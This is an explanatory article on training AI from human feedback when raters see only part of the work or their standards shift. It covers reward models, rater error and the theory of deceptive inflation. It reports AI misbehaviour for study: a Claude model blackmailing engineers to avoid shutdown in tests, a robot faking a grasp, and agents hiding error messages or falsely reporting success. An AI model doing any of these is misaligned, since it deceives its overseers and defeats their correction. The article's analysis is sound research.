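# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in dynamic environments, and the effect of diverse and transparent feedback

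## How training on human feedback works when the surroundings respond

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People judge what the system did, usually by comparing two attempts and marking the one they prefer. A training program then adjusts the system to behave more often in the ways they judged better. Researchers have applied the method to robots, games and image generators, though most people have encountered its results in chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. The present name appeared about ten years later, with the work on language models.

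Human feedback is appealing because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify. Suppose an engineer has to write a formula for what counts as success for a household robot. Whatever the formula, the robot may score well on it without helping. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted it to measure. Training the robot to copy human demonstrations avoids the formula, but it requires people who can already do the task well, and the robot rarely outperforms them. Comparing two attempts is easier for people than specifying or demonstrating good behaviour.

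The standard mathematics of RLHF assumes that what human comparisons measure stays fixed and that one comparison does not affect the next. Neither assumption is safe in a dynamic environment, where the surroundings, including the people in them, change in response to the system. The question is how this affects training, and how much it helps to collect feedback from more varied people or to open the feedback to inspection.

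### Policy, reward and trajectory

At any moment, the household robot is in some state $s$ (where it stands, where the cups are). It takes an action $a$, and the household moves to a new state. The robot picks its actions using a rule called its policy, $\pi$, where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The resulting sequence of states and actions, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, is a trajectory, $\tau$.

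A reward is a number for taking a given action in a given state. The total over a trajectory is its return:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, using a reward function that an engineer supplies. In RLHF, a person instead answers questions about trajectories, and training has to infer the reward function from those answers.

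For a chat assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. Developers often simplify further by treating one prompt and one reply as the whole trajectory, so the reply has no effect on later inputs.

### The loop

Training begins when the current policy produces two clips of behaviour, or two replies to one prompt, and a rater (anyone whose judgments are used in training, paid or not) picks the better one.

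The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives any behaviour a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one option depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\right)}$$

With equal scores, the formula gives 50%. If $\tau_1$ scores one point more, the result is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and a three-point gap gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these percentages unchanged, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

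To fit the model, write $\psi$ for its adjustable parameters and let $\tau_1^i$ stand for the option that the rater preferred in comparison $i$. The loss over $N$ comparisons is

$$L(\psi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(R_\psi(\tau_2^i)-R_\psi(\tau_1^i)\right)}$$

This loss measures how badly the scores predicted the raters' choices. If the model scores one option a point higher than the other, the comparison adds 0.31 to the sum when the rater picks that option and 1.31 when the rater picks the other. Fitting the model means lowering the average over all comparisons. The model can accommodate raters who contradict themselves, because a one-point lead gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance of being chosen and the other a 27% chance.

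With the scores in hand, the developer trains the policy to raise them. For a language model the objective usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R_\psi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, $y$ is a reply from the current policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the starting model. The policy that maximises the objective takes the starting model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by $\exp(R_\psi/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When $\beta$ is low, small differences in score have very large effects. A one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of one reply against another by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 55 when $\beta$ is 0.25.

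The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from behaviour close to the starting model's, so its scores for very different behaviour are extrapolations. Kaufmann and colleagues point to a related mismatch between fitting the reward model to predict comparisons and using it to train a policy. A reward model that predicts comparisons well can still lead to a poor policy.

Kaufmann and colleagues give a generic algorithm that repeats this loop. Each round, it draws new questions from stored behaviour, adds the answers to the dataset, refits the reward model and trains the policy further. Examples from the current version of the policy are called on-policy data. Training on these alone is usually more stable, while reusing examples from earlier versions lets the policy learn more from the same data.

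### Where fixed, independent ratings fail

The loss above treats each comparison as an independent draw from one fixed scoring rule. The developer also assumes that the comparisons resemble the situations the trained policy will meet. All of these assumptions can fail when the surroundings respond.

Each action changes the environment. If a robot leaves a mug at the edge of a table, a later accident becomes more likely, but a rater whose clip ends with the mug upright will probably call it a success. Two clips from the same afternoon share a history, so their ratings are not fully independent evidence. Early actions also determine which states come later, so a policy that behaves slightly differently can reach states that have no ratings.

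Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the vast majority of alignment training for the company's Claude 4 models was RLHF data from chats without software tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models acting as agents. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown up to 96% of the time. Anthropic thinks this behaviour came mainly from pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of text, and that the chat data failed to discourage it. When its researchers ran a scaled-down version of the later training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early. Adding tool definitions and varied background instructions to the chat exercises brought a small but significant improvement, even though no exercise required the tools. The scenarios were artificial and Anthropic was evaluating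 its own models, but the result suggests that training on conversations will not by itself carry over to behaviour over many steps.

People also react to the system, and their standards may change over time, which the formula's single, fixed $R$ does not capture. After a week of seeing what the system does, a rater may have learned to spot its mistakes, or may have come to trust it and stopped checking. Her ratings then depend partly on the policy she is judging, so training can raise the score either by improving the behaviour or by shifting her standard. Kaufmann and colleagues list as a disputed point whether RLHF gives an agent an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise. The mathematics does not rule this out, because a procedure that reinforces whatever came before a high rating will reinforce influence on the rater as well as quality.

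Retraining also changes the data. The old ratings are still accurate for the old behaviour, but the reward model now scores new behaviour that they do not cover. If raters judge the new behaviour and developers refit the reward model, its scores change, so the policy's objective changes during training (engineers call such training non-stationary). The feedback loop is tighter when developers train a system on its own output.

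OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in which a model's outputs returned to its training data and reinforced a habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", yet the word also spread to responses without the setting. According to OpenAI, the reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happened to contain the verbal tic. The model then produced it more often, and developers reused such outputs as examples for the model to imitate, which made the tic more likely still. GPT-5.5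 started training before anyone had found the cause and showed the habit too, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI does not specify whether people or an AI grader supplied the Nerdy scores, so human ratings may not have caused the habit, but the outputs would return to the training data in the same way in either case.

### Error and disagreement

Raters can contradict each other because of rater error or rater disagreement. In rater error, there is a right answer and someone missed it, for example by overlooking a gap in a proof or a bug that crashes a program. In rater disagreement, there may be no right answer because people want different things, such as a blunt reply or a gentle one. Many real questions involve both. For example, a reply about a medical diagnosis can be false and also too frank for one patient and too evasive for another.

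The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish raters' mistakes from real differences in preference. Suppose that 73 of a hundred raters choose reply A and 27 choose reply B. They might all hold the same view and each have a 27% chance of choosing wrongly, or 73 might firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The model fits the same one-point gap in reward either way. Asking the same people again would reveal the difference, because mistakes would fall on different people the second time and firm preferences would not, but a dataset with one answer per person per question doesn't allow this check. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) adds that current methods often fail to model the rater's background, the task and the earlier exchange. Without that information, it is hard to tell a firm preference from a mistake.

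Rater error and rater disagreement need different remedies. Adding raters reduces the effect of independent errors. If each rater is right 73% of the time, the majority of five is right about 87% of the time. This calculation fails if the system misleads all five in the same way, which is a real possibility once the policy has trained on their approval. Adding raters does not resolve disagreement. If 73% of raters prefer one answer, a majority vote ignores the 27% who prefer the other. How to count their votes is a problem for social choice, the theory of collective decisions.

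### What human ratings do now

Human comparisons were the main source of reward in early work on language models, but they are now one of several. *RubricHub* (2026) describes how developers began to use outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct, and how researchers then turned to rubrics for tasks with no such ground truth. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that an AI grader marks one at a time. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which deals with scoring essays and commenting on them, computes the reward as an average of the grader's marks, weighted by criterion. With pass-or-fail marks, an answer that meets criteria of weight 3 and 1 but misses one of weight 2 scores 4/6. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the drawback of this approach is its strong dependence on the quality of the grader.

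Human feedback can also shape a system indirectly, by training the model that writes its grading criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators compared pairs of research reports. A model that writes rubrics earned reward when its rubric ranked the annotators' preferred report higher, and those rubrics then supplied the reward for the system writing the reports. Human comparisons provided only one of the rubric writer's three reward terms. The other two were a format check and an AI judge's assessment of the rubric's quality.

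OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with many reward signals, each with its own weight. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. One 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a signal. OpenAI also uses such ratings outside training, when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users before release. At Anthropic, crowd workers still do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing (attempts to provoke bad behaviour), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic also has Claude generate training data, including rankings of possible responses, with a written constitution as the standard. Neither OpenAI's list of signals nor Anthropic's paragraph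 on crowd workers gives the share of feedback that comes from people.

As automatic tests take over the tasks that have a right answer, where the problem with human raters was that they made mistakes, the questions left for people will probably tend to be ones on which they disagree. When an AI grader does the marking, the disagreement likely moves to whoever writes the criteria.

### Three senses of transparent feedback

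Transparent feedback can mean several things. The simplest is that the rater can see what the system did. A rater who sees a finished report but not the searches behind it is working under partial observability, meaning that part of the system's behaviour, or of its results, is hidden. Showing the rater more does not always help. Metz and colleagues describe a trade-off between fidelity to what the system did and comprehensibility for the viewer, since the abstraction and filtering that make a display readable also leave things out. For example, a complete log from a coding agent may be perfectly faithful but useless to a rater who has only two minutes to read it.

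A rating is traceable if someone can find out where it came from, why the rater gave it, and how it affected the scores. OpenAI's goblin audit achieved this only in part, after the fact and inside the company. Staff compared outputs with and without the creature words and found the reward signal that favoured those words, but this did not show who or what had originally preferred them, or why.

The remaining sense is disclosed use, in which the developer publishes the rules that raters or graders apply and explains how it uses the results. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model, so outsiders can check the model against it. Developers disclose less about the data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form under the European Union's AI Act, states that the company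 may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and that experienced professionals helped create examples of knowledge work. The form has no entry for ratings or raters. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does list "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of text.

A company can be open in one of these ways but not another. It may publish its rules in full but show raters only final answers, or it may let raters watch every step of the work without telling them what happens to their ratings.

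## Game-playing agents and simulated robots trained from comparisons of short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this loop could train large neural networks with a practical amount of human time. Earlier researchers had trained agents on people's preferences, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano's team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, used seven Atari video games and eight simulated robot tasks. Each has a built-in reward, such as the game score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure how well it had learned. The agents are now outdated, but the experiments are still useful because they have a true reward to check against while ratings and behaviour change together.

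### How the training worked

A rater watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. The rater could also declare a tie or answer "can't tell", and the researchers dropped comparisons marked "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per answer. The researchers chose about the shortest clips for which judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, because with very short clips raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. On the robot tasks, single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons for the same result.

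The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the answers. Each network scored every step of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a rater would prefer one over the other. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% ($0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.5$). This cap reduces the effect of raters' mistakes on training. If a rater mistakenly picks a clip whose total is ten points lower, the plain formula adds about 10 to the loss, while the adjusted one adds about 3.

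The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions varied most, since answers about those pairs should improve the model more. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

While people compared clips, the policy kept training on the latest version of the reward model. Labelling was heaviest at the start. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy moving at random, and the planned labelling rate had halved after two million frames. For Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels for new behaviour would carry enough weight.

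### Results against the true reward

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with answers that a program generated from the true reward. With 1,400 of these, the robots did slightly better on average than with the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

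On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did significantly better. The instructions had told raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which proved to be a useful hint. The built-in reward also had a bonus for standing upright, but it helped less.

The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. Each game used 5,500 human comparisons, which took about five hours and would cost an estimated $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. Agents trained on human comparisons often did only about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic ones. The researchers suspected that this was because raters made mistakes, contractors were inconsistent with one another, and an uneven pace of work bunched the labels in a few parts of a game. On Qbert, the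 agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, however, it beat the baseline agent trained on the score. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas raters rewarded any progress towards passing. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers rated two of the robot tasks, so differences between individual tasks are weak evidence.

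In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot with no built-in reward for backflips learned to flip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips, and the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. This is good evidence that people can recognise behaviour they would struggle to specify, although the raters were the researchers themselves.

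### Why a reward model goes stale

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents using only labels collected at the start of training. The labels were synthetic, so rater error did not affect the results. The agents did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

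The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player often misses the ball and seldom wins a point, so early clips probably teach the reward model mostly that missing is bad. That is enough to rank early behaviour, but not behaviour in the new situations that a better player reaches. More careful raters at the start would not have fixed this, because those situations had not yet occurred. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

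New labels help only if the rater can see what went wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. This is an early case of partial observability, and theorists have since studied when actions that raters can't see cause training to produce the wrong behavior.

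### Live feedback

In an older approach, a trainer gives feedback while watching the agent act. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people taught a program to play Tetris by signalling approval or disapproval of each move. For each falling piece, the program predicted the trainer's reaction to every legal placement, using 22 measurements of the board such as column heights and the number of holes, and chose the placement with the highest prediction. It did not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who approves of a move has already considered its consequences.

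Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained agents. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Among earlier programs that learned without a trainer, the fastest learner cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Slower learners eventually did far better than the human-trained agents, with one clearing more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games. Most human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that their update rule limited how well the agents could play.

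Knox and Stone also noted that trainers expect more as a learner improves, so human reward changes over time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and they rated each step from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, others an "alright" dog that took a needlessly long detour, and others a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the long detour.

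The first step of that round was identical for everyone. Participants rated this step +9.8 on average after seeing the bad dog, −18.3 after the alright dog and −10.8 after the good dog. The change of sign after the bad dog was significant, but the difference between the other two averages was not. Participants had been told in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the label may account for some of the effect. Either way, people judged the step relative to what they expected from that learner, so a fixed score for the step cannot represent their judgments.

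MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the learner's current policy. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the learner takes action $a$ now and then follows that policy. The advantage of an action is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. If the learner almost always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 and the trainer praises it, but once the learner almost always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5 and the trainer criticizes it. The advantage of the best action falls from about 10 to nearly 0 as the learner adopts it, which would explain why trainers give less feedback over time, although they may also get tired.

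Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each piece of feedback $f$ to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. In practice, a trainer can only estimate the policy by watching the agent act.

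A co-author used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration with TAMER, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but it moved forward after the trainer gave it a single reward for this. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying still. Under COACH, any praise for staying still strengthens that behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks.

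Comparisons partly avoid the problem of raters' standards rising. A rater who sees two clips together probably applies the same standard to both, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the clips' scores. However, asking for a comparison does not determine which qualities of the clips she compares.

### Reward collected or regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters prefer the clip that contains more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond to the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip $\tau$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$ is

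$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^{*}(s_0)-\left[R(\tau)+V^{*}(s_k)\right]$$

$V^{*}(s)$ is the best total reward available from state $s$ onwards. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so $V^{*}(s_0)=-5$. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best reward available afterwards | Regret |
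|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Under the reward model's usual assumption, raters would split 50–50 between these clips. If they respond to regret instead, the same logistic formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses an example with the same totals and predicts that human readers will prefer the clip with less regret.

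Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than reward did. Reward functions learned on the regret assumption also led to policies that fitted people's interests better. They proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the original, which comparisons based on reward do not guarantee. One reason is that, in the example, two clips of equal length tie whether each step subtracts a point or adds one. Comparisons based on reward therefore cannot distinguish a reward function that makes the robot hurry to the goal from one that makes it wander forever.

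The regret model has a weakness too, because it assumes that raters can recognise good behaviour. A rater who has never played the game may see that a ship exploded but not that a manoeuvre was wise. Instructions also affect what raters judge. Christiano's contractors were told to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and the Atari instructions added that they should not worry about how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions ask raters to judge the reward collected. Knox and colleagues compare two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. A rater who followed the contractors' instructions literally would choose the first car, since nothing bad has happened to it yet, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to choose the second. They also suspect that people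 can judge by either reward or regret, and that training or the interface can influence which they use. Researchers have since tested the effect of training by teaching raters a preference model.

The regret of a clip is the sum, over its steps, of how much worse each action was than the best one available. If raters judge clips by regret but the developer fits the usual formula, which assumes they judge by total reward, the resulting scores measure the advantage of each action under the best policy, and the developer mistakes them for reward. While the environment stays the same, an agent can still do well by taking the highest-scoring action at each step, much as TAMER did. But the scores depend on the layout of the environment. If someone blocks the short route to the goal, a penalty of one point per step remains correct, but the old scores still penalise the detour that the robot now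 needs, even if the raters want the same thing as before.

The two accounts agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, provided that actions have predictable results. A chat assistant's two complete replies to one prompt meet these conditions if the developer treats the task as ending with the reply. In a longer conversation the accounts can differ again, because a reply can please the user now but make the rest of the conversation worse.

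### Ratings and several kinds of feedback

People can give other kinds of feedback besides comparisons. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations by human experts, which gave the agent a starting policy to improve on. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues tested six types of feedback across ten simulated environments: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of which kinds of situation and action are good, and comparisons between such descriptions. The two types that used descriptions generally led to the best agents. But a program generated all the feedback, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

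They also averaged the six resulting reward models. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average did as well as the best single reward model. On the two-legged Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single model, and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few selected kinds of feedback works better than combining all six, so variety in the form of feedback does not seem to help automatically.

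Fewer than half of the preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024 had been tested with people other than the researchers, according to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). The paper's method, R4, learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Ratings can show that two clips are both bad, whereas a comparison can show only which is less bad or that they tie.

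R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by the reward model's predicted returns, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3$, or about 0.67. R4 uses only the order of the classes, whereas RbRL, an older rating method, needs a fixed range of returns for each class and pushes every clip towards the middle of its range.

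Eight people rated clips from one or both of two simulated robot tasks, giving 100 ratings per task. Agents trained with R4 on these ratings learned faster and earned higher returns than agents trained with RbRL, and did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. Participants found the work easy, reporting an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they used the rating scale very differently, choosing anywhere from 4 to 12 classes, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar built-in rewards. Kharyal and colleagues trained separate reward models for each participant, so they did not test what happens when a developer has to combine different people's ratings.

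The clips also came from a fixed collection, so no participant saw an agent change in response to the ratings. Kharyal and colleagues expect raters' standards to shift as an agent improves. When they tested R4 on agents that were still learning, they used simulated ratings whose classes changed during training, with fine distinctions among poor clips early on and a single "low quality" class later. With real people, a rising standard could violate R4's assumption that every clip in a higher class is better than every clip in a lower one. If raters behave like the people who trained the virtual dog, a clip rated "good" in the first hour may be worse than one rated "neutral" in the tenth.

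## Raters who approve bad work: hidden actions and limited time

The camera angle made raters think the robot hand was grasping an object when it wasn't. Raters of software agents often see even less of the work, and when all the evidence is on screen, they may still not have time to check it.

### Training on how the work looks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what standard RLHF does when the policy sees everything and the rater does not. Their rater sees only an observation $o(\tau)$ of the trajectory $\tau$, such as a log file. Several trajectories may produce the same log, so she gives each candidate $\tau'$ a probability, $B(\tau'\mid o(\tau))$, and judges the log by the average return she expects:

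$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid o(\tau))\,R(\tau')$$

$R$ is the true return by her own standards. She compares logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but with $R_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $R$. The developer's software treats her comparisons as if she had seen everything. If each trajectory always produces the same log, then with enough comparisons the software learns $R_{\text{obs}}$ and trains the policy to maximise how good its work looks. The same holds for direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions optimistic, because this rater lacks information but otherwise chooses sensibly, while real raters have other weaknesses.

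For any trajectory, the rater may overestimate or underestimate the return:

$$E^{+}(\tau)=\max\left(0,\;R_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-R(\tau)\right),\qquad E^{-}(\tau)=\max\left(0,\;R(\tau)-R_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\right)$$

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the rater and raises her average overestimation. It shows *overjustification* if it lowers her average underestimation but earns less true return. Neither definition requires intent. An overjustifying agent tries to prove the quality of its work when it would do better to spend that effort on the work itself. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who uses the whole weekly meeting to go through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

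Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF replaces the best policy with a worse one that looks better. The reason is simple. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of a policy (without the drift penalty used for language models), $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average apparent return, and $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $\bar{E}^{-}$ the average errors. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar{E}^{+}(\pi)-\bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

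The policy that RLHF selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. The rater must therefore overestimate the selected policy more than the best one, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

### An agent that hides its error messages

The main example is an agent that installs software from a command line. It earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and 10 more for installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, which keeps failures out of the log but still lets successes appear. If it hides a failure this way, it loses a further $r$ points because the rater dislikes concealment.

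A log that mentions only the drivers is therefore ambiguous. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of $-4-r$. If the rater gives the hidden failure a probability of $p_H$, she values this log at

$$(1-p_H)\cdot 1+p_H(-4-r)=1-p_H(5+r)$$

A failure that shows up in the log has a total of −4. Hiding errors looks better than showing them if $1-p_H(5+r)>-4$, which means

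$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r=1$, the agent learns to hide errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. With $r=20$, just over 20% is enough to remove the incentive to hide them.

The truly best policy depends on how likely CUDA is to install. The table shows two cases calculated from the paper's formulas with $r=1$. In the first, the installation succeeds 50% of the time and the rater's suspicion $p_H$ is 50%. In the second, it succeeds 10% of the time and her suspicion is 90%.

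| Policy | True return (50% success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install drivers, then stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Attempt CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, the agent should attempt it and show any errors. RLHF instead selects the policy that hides them, which looks 1.5 points better to the rater than it is, a failure called deceptive inflation. When success is unlikely, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious rater reads the resulting log as a probable cover-up. This leads to overjustification, in which RLHF selects the policy that attempts the installation and shows any errors, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail. The true return falls from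 1 to −2.5.

If CUDA has some chance of installing, but less than one in three, standard RLHF never produces a policy that stops, however suspicious the rater is. An attempt with hidden errors either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping, so on average it looks better to the rater.

In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and a successful installation leaves no message in the log. If the rater is trusting, the agent can skip the installation and she will assume it worked. If she is suspicious, the agent turns on detailed logging that she would rather not read. A simulated booking assistant similarly exploits what its user can't see when it tells them that a failed booking went through.

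One person who can inspect the machine would be more useful here than a hundred more people reading the log, because none of them would know whether the agent hid an error.

### Allowing for what the rater missed

If a developer knew what the rater believed when they saw each log, the training software could account for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater on four versions of their examples. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, although they attributed one of those successes to luck, while standard RLHF found it in none.

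The remaining failure came from information missing from the ratings. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off, so the ratings determine only the average value of these two kinds of success. The learned scores can be extremely high for success with errors switched off, as long as they are low enough for ordinary success to keep the average the same. More ratings of the same logs would not rule this out.

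In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, and beliefs vary from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return, but the proof applies only where the ratings leave no ambiguity about the return. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this line of theory. It treats standard RLHF as the case in which the developer uses a wrong model of the rater's beliefs, so RLHF is no longer guaranteed to recover the right return.

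The rater's beliefs may also change as she gets to know the system. Lang and colleagues show that if she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true returns would be equal even if she saw no log. A rater who discovered that an agent habitually hides errors would start to treat silence as a sign of failure, and hiding errors would no longer improve the agent's ratings. But the next round of training would change the policy, and what she had learned about the old one might mislead her about the new one. Their model leaves this out because it keeps the rater's beliefs fixed.

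### Persuasive answers under a time limit

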